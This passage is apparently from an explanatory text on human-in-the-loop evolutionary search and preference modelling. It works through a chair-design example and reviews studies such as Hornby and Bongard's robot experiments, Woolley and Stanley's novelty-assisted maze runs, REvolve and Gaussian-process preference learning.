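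If people want different things, there may be no right answer for the majority to find. When 60% of raters prefer upright chairs and 40% prefer reclining ones, adding raters only makes it more certain that the upright chair will win. Averaging their ratings could instead favour a half-reclined chair that nobody would have picked. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one rater ranks three chairs A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A search that follows their votes could replace A with C, C with B and B with A indefinitely.

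When raters disagree, a designer can ask each of them the same questions again to find out whether they are guessing or have different tastes. Raters who are guessing will change many of their answers, while raters with different tastes will repeat theirs. If their tastes differ, separate searches for the groups that disagree are likely to work better than a vote.

### Smaller displays, coarser scales and more people

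The information in a choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates shown. Doubling the display from 16 candidates to 32 raises the information from 4 bits to 5, but the person has twice as many candidates to look at. Picking the best of 16 gives a quarter of a bit per candidate viewed, while picking the better of two gives half a bit. Small displays are therefore more efficient when each candidate takes real time to inspect, as with a melody or a chair that someone has to sit in. Large displays are fine if the person can take in a whole screen of pictures at a glance.

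The evidence for coarser rating scales is somewhat better. Takagi argues that deciding between 62 and 63 points out of 100 is tiring because nobody can perceive the difference. He and his colleagues found that scales with a few levels, such as five or seven, significantly reduced fatigue. Coarse scores discard information, but in their simulations this slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human user would have stopped.

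Pairwise comparisons tire users less than absolute scores, but a knockout tournament ranks the losers poorly because the second-best candidate may lose to the best one in the first round. In the abstract of a later talk, Takagi recommends interactive differential evolution, in which the user compares each new candidate only with its own parent. He writes that this method tires users less and converges faster, and he calls it the best framework at the time.

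In the sound experiments Takagi describes, small changes to the interface affected how well users did. They did better when they could replay the best sound so far instead of having to remember it. Playing each new sound automatically worked better than letting users choose from 20 buttons, even though it gave them less control. To relieve boredom, the experimenters also varied the recording that users were adjusting. A new recording for each generation worked better than the same one throughout or a different one for each candidate.

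A person can also reduce the number of variables left to search. In a system for reconstructing faces, users could freeze a feature once they were happy with it, so that mutation left it alone. Each step took 30% longer, but the whole search finished sooner and the final face was significantly closer to the target. The bound from Teytaud and Gelly suggests why this works. The minimum number of comparisons grows with d, so freezing four of the chair's 12 numbers would cut that minimum by a third.

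Lehman mentions that interactive evolution can go beyond the limits of one person's patience by learning a model of the user's judgements or by involving many users. If 50 people share 1,500 judgements, each has five minutes' work. The total work stays the same, however, and the designer has to decide how to combine the users' answers unless they work separately, as on Picbreeder.

### Reviewing rules instead of candidates

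An expert who knows why a design is bad conveys more by giving the reason than by rejecting examples one by one. In an early case from Takagi's survey, a search had failed to find rules that would make a robot fetch a flag without hitting other robots. The researchers looked at the rules in generation 21, pointed out the ones that got the robot to the flag, and told the program to search near those. It found a successful set in generation 23. A single run is weak evidence, but the idea has since been tested more carefully.

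In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) asked experts to review rules for configuring software. Each task was to find good settings for a system, such as a database, after measuring only 24 configurations. A language model first proposed up to ten rules. An expert marked each rule as valid, invalid, in need of modification or unsure, and then answered one follow-up question per email. The language model used the approved rules to suggest four of the 24 configurations, and an ordinary optimiser chose most of the rest. They used the same rules in 20 separate runs.

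The experts' workload was small. Nine experts with 2 to 30 years of experience each took part in 6 to 10 exchanges over 5 to 17 days. Their first replies were at most 19 lines long, and later ones were one to three lines. In the database task, the language model proposed a rule that kept one safety setting on to reduce the risk of corruption when another was off. The expert replied that this made no sense if the goal was to reduce risk, and the rule was removed. Ten verdicts with four options each convey at most 20 bits, but a written correction can convey much more, and a rule applies to every candidate the search produces.

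The method with expert review was in the top statistical group on seven of eight tasks, but so was EZR, a simple optimiser that used the same number of measurements and needed neither an expert nor a language model. The budget of 24 leaves out an estimated 6 to 48 look-ups of measured results per expert. These were used to prepare the follow-up questions, though only the experts' wording carried over to the final runs. In another method, the language model checked its own suggestions against its own rules, for about half a cent per run. On 49 tasks, this method was in the top group 39 times and EZR 32 times. Checking suggestions against rules therefore seems to help, but the study doesn't show that a human has to do it.

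These tasks may make it hard for experts to show their value, because a computer can measure the speed of a database directly. Expert rules could matter more for qualities without a formula, if the expert can put the rules into words. An ergonomist can probably give several useful rules about seat height, but a witness who can't describe a face can't give any. Experts also disagree about rules. Two of the nine worked on the same model of software projects, and both saw a rule that more changes to the requirements would raise costs and leave teams idle. One accepted the rule unchanged, and the other replied that it didn't apply to small changes.

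## Dividing the work between a computed score and a person

In most design problems, a computer can measure some of the qualities that matter, and a person has to judge the rest. These problems fall between the search for a light chair, which a computer can run alone, and the search for a face that only one witness knows, where only the witness can judge the likeness. Whoever sets up the search has to decide which candidates the person sees, when they see them, and whether a good score can make up for a poor impression.

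### Showing the person only the best scorers

The simplest arrangement is a filter. The computer scores every candidate, and the person chooses among the few with the highest scores. For example, the computer might generate 1,000 chair designs that can hold the required load and show the person the lightest 20. At 10 seconds per design, the review takes a little over three minutes instead of the nearly three hours needed for all 1,000.

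The main risk is that the filter discards the chair the person would have wanted. How likely this is depends on how the score relates to the person's taste. Suppose both follow a bell curve across the 1,000 chairs. If taste is unrelated to weight, the person's favourite has a 2% chance of being among the lightest 20. If the person tends to like light chairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between lightness and taste, the chance rises to about 31%. But padding adds weight, so the person may tend to like heavier chairs. If the correlation is −0.3, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

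The person may be happy with another chair. But with the same negative correlation, showing only the 20 lightest chairs improves the display in weight and makes it worse in every other respect. The best of those 20 would typically please the person more than about 85% of the full set would, compared with about 97% for the best of 20 chairs picked at random.

Filtering in every generation does more damage than filtering once at the end, because the discarded candidates leave no offspring. *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to swing along underneath a row of rungs. Some of the evolved robots climbed between the rungs and walked across the top. A person who sees one of these beside a robot that swings correctly but soon falls off can choose the swinging robot, and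 the search can then improve it. If the person saw only the robots that had travelled farthest, they might never see the swinging robot.

A filter is safer when it enforces a requirement than when it ranks candidates. A chair that breaks under load is useless however comfortable it is, so the computer can discard it without asking anyone. There is no comparable reason to keep the 20 lightest chairs and discard the 21st. The designer could reject chairs that break or are too heavy to lift, and then show people a varied or random sample of the rest.

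Another safeguard is to add some rejected candidates to the display. If the person would prefer 5% of the rejects to anything that passed, a random sample of 20 rejects will include at least one of these 64% of the time. This check takes about three more minutes and helps the designer see whether the filter is too strict.

### Adding the score to a rating

With a weighted sum, the person rates each candidate, the computer measures it, and a formula adds the two numbers. Suppose lightness and comfort both run from 0 to 1 and count equally. An uncomfortable chair with a lightness of 0.95 and a comfort of 0.2 scores 0.575, which beats a chair with 0.55 on both. If comfort counts for 60% of the total, the uncomfortable chair drops to 0.5 and loses.

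The designer therefore has to decide how much comfort a kilogram is worth, usually before anyone has seen what the search can produce. Equal weights may not give the two qualities equal influence. If the rater scores nearly every chair between 0.4 and 0.6 for comfort, while lightness scores vary over the whole range, the lighter chair will have the higher combined score in most comparisons.

Multiplying the two numbers makes it harder for a very high score on one quality to make up for a very low score on the other. The uncomfortable chair then gets 0.19 and the other 0.30. But multiplication also fixes the tradeoff between the two qualities, and the person may not agree with it. Both formulas need a human rating for every candidate, so the search has to stay small unless a model supplies most of the ratings.

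### Keeping the score and the judgement separate

The computer can also keep the two numbers separate. In *multi-objective search*, one candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The computer keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, which form the *Pareto front*. A chair that the person rates above all others can't be dominated, so the computer keeps it however heavy it is.

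This protection weakens the search when there are many objectives. If 100 chairs vary independently on each quality, about 5 will be undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. With five objectives, the computer has little basis for choosing parents, and a person choosing from the undominated chairs still has about 44 to look at.

*Combining fitness-based search and user modeling in evolutionary robotics* (Bongard and Hornby, 2013) used separate objectives to help a simulated four-legged robot walk around a wall to a target. The fitness was 1/(1 + D), where D is the average difference between the readings of the robot's five light sensors during the run and the readings they would have at the target. This rewards a robot for approaching the target, so the search tends to get stuck on robots that walk up to the wall and stop, which can score up to about 0.88. A person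 watching can see that a robot heading for the end of the wall is more promising, even if its score is lower.

Nobody could rate every robot, so the user compared pairs, and a small neural network learned to predict these preferences. The search treated the predicted preference and the fitness score as separate objectives. A third objective favoured candidates that had entered the population recently, which gave new approaches time to develop before competing with refined ones. In The Approximate User, an earlier system by Hornby and Bongard (2012), the user model alone guided the search. In the 2013 experiment, combining the fitness function with the user model led to a solution in less time than using either alone.

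Hornby and Bongard also describe a 2014 follow-up on the same task, which tested two users guiding one search. This version multiplied the fitness by the predicted preference and used simulated users instead of people. One kind of user always preferred the robot that was farther right halfway through its run, and the other kind preferred the one farther left. Either direction leads around the wall. Each user gave one preference a minute for 30 minutes.

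Runs produced a robot that got around the wall in 53 of 300 cases with one user (17.7%), 86 of 300 with two users who agreed (28.7%), and 25 of 300 with two who disagreed (8.3%). Hornby and Bongard conclude that agreeing users do better together. However, if two users ran separate searches, each on their own computer, at least one would succeed about 32% of the time (1 − 0.823²). Pooling their preferences therefore seems to save computing more than it improves their guidance.

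The program tried to fit one model to both users' preferences. If that failed, it kept a separate model for each user and scored each robot by the higher of the two models' predictions. But when the users wanted opposite things, it still used the joint model in 53% of the generations, so it often failed to detect the conflict. Training several models also took time away from the search. These results support running separate searches for people whose tastes differ.

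The simulated users made the task easier than it would be with people because they never made a mistake or changed their minds. The model also received sensor readings from halfway through the run, the same moment at which the simulated users compared the robots' positions. A person might react to a limp in the last few seconds, which those readings would not show.

### Preferences about the balance between computed objectives

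Sometimes the computer can measure every objective, but only a person can say how much each one matters. For instance, a chair's weight and cost are both easy to calculate, but a person has to decide how much more a buyer should pay to save a kilogram. In *preference-based multi-objective search*, the person compares a few candidates, and the algorithm uses the answers to concentrate on the part of the Pareto front that the person seems to want.

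Suppose that f1 is lightness and f2 is low cost, both between 0 and 1, and that the person's overall value for a chair is w × f1 + (1 − w) × f2. The weight w is unknown. The person prefers chair A, with scores of (0.8, 0.3), to chair B, with (0.5, 0.7). That means

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w),

which simplifies to 0.7w > 0.4, so w is above 0.571. The person also prefers chair C, with (0.6, 0.6), to chair D, with (0.9, 0.1). Chair C is worth 0.6 whatever the weight, and chair D is worth 0.1 + 0.8w, so w must be below 0.625.

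Two answers have narrowed w to about 5% of its original range. Chair A is worth 0.3 + 0.5w, which is more than chair C's 0.6 only if w is above 0.6. So only A and C could still be the person's favourite among the four, and asking the person to compare them next would identify which it is.

NEMO-II, an algorithm developed by Jürgen Branke, Salvatore Greco and their colleagues, uses this reasoning inside an evolutionary search. The person compares candidates at intervals, and the algorithm uses all the value functions that fit the answers so far. A candidate goes in the first group if at least one of those functions ranks it best in the population. After removing that group, the algorithm finds the next one in the same way. It therefore doesn't have to settle on a single weight when several fit the answers.

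The calculation goes wrong if the value a person places on a chair isn't a weighted sum of its two scores. Suppose someone prefers a balanced chair at (0.5, 0.5) to both (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). The first preference requires w to be below 0.429, and the second requires it to be above 0.571, so no weight satisfies both. The preferences are still reasonable, because the person might judge a chair by its worse quality, which would make the balanced chair worth 0.5 and each of the others 0.2.

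A program that can only use a weighted sum has to treat one of these answers as a mistake. With a weight of 0.5, it scores the lopsided chairs at 0.55 each and discards the balanced one. A later version of NEMO-II starts with a weighted sum and, when no weights fit the answers, switches to a more flexible formula that can represent a preference for balance. Because more formulas then fit any given set of answers, the person may have to make more comparisons before the search can narrow.

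Contradictory answers can also come from ordinary mistakes, and the program can't identify the cause from a single contradiction. In the worked example, one wrong answer would have excluded the true weight for the rest of the search. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits* (2024) treats the answers as uncertain. Its method groups similar candidates and gathers repeated comparisons between the groups, without assuming a particular formula for the person's preferences.

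These methods can only balance the objectives someone has programmed. If comfort isn't one of them, the person can weight lightness and cost however they like and still end up with a hard seat.

### Alternating between automatic search and human choice

A designer can let the computer and the person take turns instead of combining a score and a judgement for each candidate. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested this with simulated robots that had to navigate a maze. A search that rewards getting closer to the exit gets stuck in dead ends near it, because the robot has to move away from the exit for a while to reach it.

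The user saw the paths of 12 robots, selected the promising ones, and chose one of three operations. *Step* bred one new generation from the selected robots, as in ordinary interactive evolution. *Optimize* ran an automatic search for robots that came closer to the exit. *Novelty* ran novelty search, which favours unusual behaviour, and then showed the user a new set of 12.

To measure novelty, the program recorded where each robot ended up and calculated its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

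ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ1) + … + dist(x, μk)],

where x is the robot's final position, μ1 to μk are the positions nearest to it, and k was 15. A high value means that few robots have ended up in that area. The measure ignores whether the area is anywhere near the exit, and leaves it to the user to decide which of the new robots are worth pursuing.

Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions to a medium maze and five to a hard one. Woolley and Stanley compared these 30 runs per maze with 30 runs of each alternative. Five other people used a version without the Novelty operation. Woolley and Stanley also tested a fitness function that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route, to see whether knowing the route was enough to explain the users' success.

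| Method | Robots tested, medium maze | Robots tested, hard maze | Human choices, medium maze | Human choices, hard maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice with Novelty | 6,729 | 7,481 | 30 | 32 |
| Human choice without Novelty | 12,741 | 24,447 | 149 | 1,180 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 | – | – |
| Fitness with waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 | – | – |
| Fitness (distance to exit) | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded | – | – |

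With Novelty available, users took under seven minutes per solution on average to solve the hard maze, and made about one choice for every 234 robots the computer tested. The resulting networks were simpler, averaging 0.5 hidden units on the hard maze, compared with 3.3 for novelty search alone. Users tended to choose Novelty early and Optimize near the end, once they had found a robot that only needed refining.

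The comparison with waypoints suggests the users contributed more than knowledge of the route. Woolley and Stanley think people also noticed unnecessary loops and other signs that a robot would be hard to improve, even if it had got farther along the correct path. A designer could perhaps write a penalty for loops, but would first have to realise that loops mattered.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from Novelty. The two groups of users were small and made up of different people, and runs by the same person are not independent. The Step operation also made larger changes to the networks in the version without Novelty. The average of 1,180 choices has a standard deviation of 1,838, so a few very long runs probably account for much of it. Still, the difference between 32 choices and more than a thousand is large enough that Novelty very likely helped.

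The weak point of this arrangement is the measure of difference. The computer can show people a variety of final positions because someone decided that final positions mattered. If the user cared about how smoothly the robots moved, 12 robots that ended in 12 different places might all be equally jerky. A long run of Optimize is also risky because, like any automated search, it can exploit a flaw in the fitness function, and the user sees the result only after the search has moved on from the better alternatives.

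In these robot experiments, the person helped the search towards a goal the computer could already check, such as passing the wall or reaching the exit. Researchers need such a goal to count successes, but this means the experiments don't show whether these arrangements work as well when the goal is comfort or beauty. A person may have even more to contribute there.

### Computing an archive before asking anyone

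With a quality-diversity search such as MAP-Elites, the person can wait until the search ends and choose from the finished grid. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) replaces many of the measurements with a learned model, so a designer can fill the grid even when each simulation is slow.

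Several people can choose from the same archive without influencing the search. For example, one buyer can pick an upright chair and another a reclining one.

A grid with 20 divisions on each side has 400 cells, which would take a person about 67 minutes to look through at 10 seconds each. If neighbouring cells contain similar chairs, the person can save time by looking first at 16 chairs spread across the grid and then at the neighbours of the one they like best.

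A person choosing from the grid can't make up for poorly chosen features. If the grid varies only seat height and back angle, every chair in it may have a hard seat. Adding seat softness as a third feature would preserve some padded chairs, but dividing softness into 20 levels would expand the grid from 400 cells to 8,000. Designers therefore can't add a feature for everything that somebody might care about.

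The person can also step in before the archive is complete. *EvoRobogami* (Huang, Howard and colleagues, 2022) mentions a tool for designing game levels in which users select levels from the archive, edit them, and return them to the search. Preliminary work with it suggested that people's designs could open up areas the search had not reached.

### Starting from human designs

People can also contribute before the search starts. Huang and colleagues asked 13 students with some experience of robot design to build simulated walking robots, which became part of the first population. The search then ran without further human input.

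The robots had two to six legs and a fixed pattern of movement, so the students designed only the bodies. The score was the distance a robot walked forwards in 30 simulated seconds, minus half the distance it drifted sideways. Each student could revise a design ten times for each of three terrains: flat ground, ground with regular bumps, and a valley with one vertical and one sloping wall, where a robot benefited from having different legs on its two sides.

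Huang and colleagues started each run with 30 robots, of which 0, 5, 15, 25 or 30 were the students' best designs and the rest were random. They ran each mixture ten times on each terrain, using MAP-Elites with a grid for body length and variation in leg length. The table gives the best robot's distance-based score, averaged over the ten runs for the evolved robots.

| Terrain | Best student design | Evolved from 30 random robots | Evolved from 25 student designs and 5 random robots |
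|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 11.96 | 12.19 | 17.29 |
| Bumps | 9.20 | 10.68 | 13.89 |
| Valley | 3.14 | 13.45 | 10.84 |

The student designs clearly helped on flat ground and on the bumps. The benefit lasted through 2,000 rounds of evolution, even though better descendants had often replaced the original designs by then. But in the valley, the search did better without them. Most of the students' robots were symmetrical, so they drew the search towards an unpromising kind of body. The average score over the whole archive was also lower with the 25 student designs (5.83) than without them (6.52).

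Huang and colleagues conclude that the students' designs helped in every case, but their valley results contradict this. Their more cautious conclusion, that human designs help when people understand the problem, fits the evidence better. Checking the scores of the human designs can give a designer early warning that people don't understand the problem. The students' valley robots averaged only 1.24, compared with 7.4 on flat ground.

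Including some random candidates helped even when the students' intuition was good. On flat ground, starting with 30 student designs gave a lower average score across the archive than starting with 25. The experiment doesn't show how much it mattered that people made the designs, since any set of high-scoring robots might have given the search a similar head start. The students' taste also played no part once the search had begun. If a student had given a robot short legs because they looked elegant, the search would have kept them only if they also helped the robot walk.

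### Letting people change the score

When the score rewards the wrong thing, a person can reject bad candidates in every generation or change what the computer rewards. In Hornby and Bongard's example of the robot that walked across the top of the rungs, the user can place planks just above the rungs, so that a robot trying to climb up hits them. One such change affects every later candidate. Lehman points to a similar idea in NERO, a video game in which a player changes the environment and the settings of the fitness function while the characters evolve.

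REvolve, which Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies evolutionary search to the score itself in a repeating cycle. They tested it on driving, humanoid walking and handling objects, where people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it.

1. A language model writes several *reward functions*, short programs that score an agent's behaviour from moment to moment.
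2. The computer trains a separate agent with each reward function.
3. People watch recordings of two agents at a time and choose the one that behaves better.
4. The reward functions whose agents did well in these comparisons become parents, and the language model alters or combines them to write new ones.

The human comparisons act as the fitness function for the reward functions. People don't need to understand the code, and a single judgement of a recording can influence a score that the computer applies many times during training. Hazra and colleagues report that agents trained with these reward functions outperformed those trained with rewards from competing methods.

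This requires little human judgement but a lot of computing, since every new reward function needs a newly trained agent. The people also judge the recorded behaviour rather than the reward function itself. A function that rewards speed a little too much might produce sensible driving in a briefly trained agent but reckless driving after longer training or on an emptier road. Because the function is a readable program, an expert could inspect it for such faults, which would be much harder with a neural network that predicts people's preferences.

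People can also describe in words what they want the score to reward. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a conversation into an optimisation problem. A user planning a trip might say they prefer culture to shopping. A language model suggests places to visit, and the user selects the ones to consider. The model then gives each place a preference score, perhaps 5 points for a museum and 1 for a market, and estimates how long a visit takes. An online map supplies the travel times, and the user sets the total time available.

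Put simply, a conventional solver then looks for the route whose places have the highest total preference score, while keeping the total visiting and travel time below the limit. The user can look at the route, ask for changes in ordinary language, and run the solver again. Kuroki and colleagues leave the calculation to a solver because language models don't reliably satisfy constraints when they write a plan themselves. In their evaluation, the solver's routes kept to the time limit better and included more places than those people made with the baseline tools.

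The solver's plan is only as good as the scores and time estimates it receives. Suppose a user has three hours and can visit either a large museum, which is worth 5 points and takes all three hours, or three small churches, which are worth 2 points each and take an hour apiece, including travel. The solver will choose the churches because they total 6 points, even if the museum was the reason for the trip. The user can see that the museum is missing and ask for it back. But if the language model has underestimated how long the museum takes, the plan will look fine until the user gets there.

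## Preference models: predicting human judgements and choosing what to ask

A *preference model* is trained on human judgements to predict how people would judge new candidates. One example is the small network in Bongard and Hornby's wall experiment that learned which simulated robots a user preferred. Such a model can score thousands of chairs in the time a person needs to judge one, so a search for comfort or beauty can run almost as fast as a search for lightness. However, the model is still a proxy, and a search can exploit its mistakes, as the next section explains.

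### The loop

The computer alternates between asking people and searching on its own.

1. People compare a first batch of candidates, usually random ones.
2. The computer fits a model that predicts their answers as well as possible.
3. An evolutionary search runs for several generations, using the model's predictions as its fitness function.
4. The computer selects a few of the resulting candidates and shows them to people, who compare them.
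5. The computer adds the new answers to the old ones, refits the model and returns to step 3.

The loop ends when somebody sees a candidate they want or when the raters run out of time. In The Approximate User, Hornby and Bongard carry out step 3 by breeding a population five times the number of designs displayed for 25 generations. With 15 designs on the screen, that comes to 1,875 predictions between screens.

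Step 5 matters because the first batch is a poor sample of what the search produces later. A model trained on random chairs learns that people dislike a seat sloping at 40 degrees, but it learns little about how they choose between two good chairs, which it will have to predict after a few rounds.

The program can also infer some answers without asking. If a person prefers chair A to chair B, and B to C, the program can assume they prefer A to C. In an example from Hornby and Bongard, five answers about six designs yield nine preferences this way. The assumption fails when preferences form a cycle, or when the person's taste changes between answers.

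### From comparisons to utilities

A comparison has a winner and a loser but no score, so the computer needs a rule that connects scores to answers. The most common rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each candidate a positive strength s and assumes that a person chooses a over b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)).

A chair with three times the strength of another therefore wins three comparisons out of four. It is easier to work with a score that can take any value, positive or negative, so we can write s = exp(u) and call u the candidate's *utility*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(u(a)) gives

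P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

Two chairs with equal utility each win half the time. If chair A's utility is 1 higher than chair B's, A wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The predictions depend only on the difference between two chairs' utilities, so adding 5 to every chair's utility leaves them unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show which chair people like best but not whether they like it at all. A designer can get around this by including a chair that people already consider acceptable and checking which candidates beat it.

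To fit the utilities, the computer looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. If the answers are independent, the probability of all of them together, called the *likelihood*, is the product of the separate probabilities:

L = product over all comparisons of 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(winner) − u(loser)))).

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. If p is the probability that A wins, the likelihood is proportional to p³(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.75. The corresponding utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If A wins all four, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows and never reaches a maximum. Four wins are weak evidence that A will always win, so programs usually add a penalty for very large utilities.

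Separate utilities for chairs A and B don't help with a chair that nobody has seen. A preference model therefore calculates utility from a candidate's features, using either a weighted sum or a neural network. With a weighted sum, the computer can learn from each answer by changing every weight in proportion to

(1 − P) × (winner's feature − loser's feature),

where P is the probability the model had given to the actual winner. If softness had contributed to a correct prediction at P = 0.73, its weight changes by 0.27 times the difference in softness. If the model had given the winner only 0.27, the weight changes by 0.73 times the difference. Surprising answers therefore change the model more than expected ones.

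The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish one person's hesitation from disagreement between people. A 60–40 split between two chairs produces a utility gap of 0.41 whether one person wavers or six people out of ten firmly prefer the first chair. It also can't represent a cycle of preferences, because no set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Knowing how uncertain a prediction is

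A fitted utility function is a best guess that doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani, 2005) addresses this with a *Gaussian process*, which represents many possible utility functions and how plausible each one is. Before anyone answers a question, the model treats similar candidates as likely to have similar utilities. A common formula for the correlation between two candidates' utilities is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between their features and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 when d equals ℓ and 0.01 when d equals 3ℓ.

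Each answer then makes some utility functions more plausible and others less so. Chu and Ghahramani assume that a person's impression of a candidate is its utility plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever candidate makes the better impression, so

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The √2 appears because both impressions contain an error. The curve is close in shape to the Bradley-Terry one. The exact combination of these assumptions with the answers has no simple form, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a bell curve centred on the most plausible utilities. For every candidate, including those that nobody has judged, the result is an expected utility and a standard deviation.

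Suppose the best chair so far has a utility of 1.2, and two new chairs each have an expected utility of 1.0. The first closely resembles chairs that people have judged, so its standard deviation is only 0.1, and it has about a 2% chance of being better than the current best. The second is unlike anything people have judged, so its standard deviation is 1, and its chance is about 42%. A model that predicted only expected utility would rank the two chairs equally, although only the second is likely to be worth a rater's time.

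The computing time for a Gaussian process grows roughly with the cube of the number of judged candidates, so doubling that number makes it take about eight times as long. This is no problem for a few hundred chairs, but with many thousands of judgements, researchers often train several neural networks instead and use the networks' disagreement as a rougher measure of uncertainty.

### Choosing the next question

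The loop's fourth step does not specify which candidates people should see. If the computer shows the designs the model rates highest, people look at good designs and may find one they want. Their answers also correct the model's overestimates, which would otherwise misdirect the search. But the top-rated designs are often closely related, and a choice between near-identical chairs reveals little about people's preferences.

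If the computer shows the candidates with the most uncertain utilities instead, people spend much of their time on hopeless ones. A chair with its seat at chest height may be unlike anything they have judged, but they don't need to see it. A common compromise ranks candidates by

expected utility + κ × standard deviation,

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. With κ = 1, the two new chairs above score 1.1 and 2.0, so the unfamiliar one comes first. The chest-high chair would probably have a low enough expected utility to stay off the screen.

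When people compare pairs, the computer can also estimate how much it would learn from each answer. Suppose two models fit the answers so far equally well. The expected information gain from a new question is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the binary entropy, the measure of unpredictability used earlier for raters' errors. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if we knew which model was right. The table gives some examples, with each prediction being the probability that the person picks the first chair.

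| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | First term | Second term | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A simpler rule would ask about pairs whose average prediction is closest to 0.5, but it would treat the first and last rows the same. The answer will strongly favour one model over the other in the first row, but it will favour neither in the last, because both models predict 0.5 there.

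Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson built an early system that used a population of evolved networks to choose which pair the user would compare next. Hornby and Bongard's The Approximate User instead shows several designs that its three networks rate highly.

An informative answer isn't always useful. For example, two models may make very different predictions about which of two ugly chairs a person will think is worse, but the answer won't help anyone choose a chair. One solution is to ask the person to compare the chairs that each plausible model rates highest. A full screen of questions also needs some variety, because the 15 most informative ones could all be about the same feature, such as armrests.

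Questions chosen this way are a bad test of the model because the computer picked them for having answers that were hard to predict. A better test is to ask about a few random pairs from the current population and keep those answers out of the fitting. If the model predicts them poorly, the search is relying on it too soon.

### The same method with a simulator in place of a person

Engineers use a similar loop when each measurement is slow. In *surrogate-assisted search*, a fast model predicts the result of each measurement, and the computer makes the real measurement only for candidates that seem worth measuring. The quality-diversity method of Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, mentioned earlier, applies this to aerofoils, the cross-sections of wings.

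1. The computer simulates the airflow around a first set of shapes and fits a Gaussian process to the results.
2. It runs MAP-Elites on the model instead of the simulator, scoring each shape by its expected performance plus a bonus for uncertainty.
3. It picks shapes from across the resulting grid, simulates them and refits the model. Then it goes back to step 2.
4. When the budget runs out, it runs MAP-Elites once more without the bonus.

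The last step drops the bonus because a shape whose performance is uncertain is worth testing but risky to use for a wing. Gaier and colleagues report finding better shapes in every cell than ordinary MAP-Elites did, with several orders of magnitude fewer simulations.

The preference loop uses a rater instead of a simulator, and comparisons instead of measurements. Its results are harder to check because a person would have to sit in every chair in the finished grid, whereas a computer can simulate every shape overnight.

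### How much human effort the models save

*Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) combined partial rankings with a learned fitness function in interactive genetic algorithms (iGAs), a form of interactive evolution. A University of Illinois patent on the same approach, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes the procedure in detail. The user compares pairs of candidates in a knockout tournament. If the answers form a cycle, the program deletes the oldest answer. For each candidate, the program counts how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and how many beat it. The program ranks the candidates from these counts and trains a support vector machine, a standard method for learning from examples, to predict the ranking. It then searches for new candidates with high predicted ranks and combines them with an equal number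 of old ones for the next round.

Some earlier systems scored a new candidate by averaging the scores of the most similar old ones. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so such a model can't predict that a new candidate will beat everything seen so far, and it does little to guide the search beyond the best candidates already found.

The University of Illinois patent claims three to seven times fewer human evaluations. In the test it describes, one person with no experience of interactive optimisation searched for strings of 4 to 32 binary digits, ten times for each length, without being told that more ones were better. The inventors compared the results with a theoretical prediction for an ordinary interactive search, so nobody did the same task without the model. The problem, known as OneMax, also suits the model unusually well, because each digit contributes separately to the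 score, as a weighted sum assumes. Taste in chairs is rarely so simple, since whether a high back looks right may depend on whether it is on an armchair or a stool.

In a second application, people used the same method to tune a speech synthesiser by ear. Only two of 15 sessions ended with contradictory answers, which the inventors report as a clear improvement on ordinary interactive evolution. Part of the improvement may come from asking fewer questions, which gives people fewer chances to contradict themselves.

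Quiroz, Louis and colleagues report a tenfold reduction, also on OneMax, compared with a standard interactive search that uses a small population. In their method, the user picks a favourite from a small subset of a large population every few generations.

Hornby and Bongard tested The Approximate User on drawing a square from four connected lines. The user was a program rather than a person, and it scored each drawing by its angles, the lengths of its sides and the gap between its ends. One version of the model predicted which of two drawings the user would prefer. The other sorted past drawings into levels of preference and learned to predict a drawing's level. Both beat an ordinary interactive search, but the pairwise version was faster. Sorting into levels probably adds errors, because a drawing that has never lost goes into the top level even if it has only been compared with bad ones.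 At best, the system was 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable at producing near-optimal squares.

#### A test with real users

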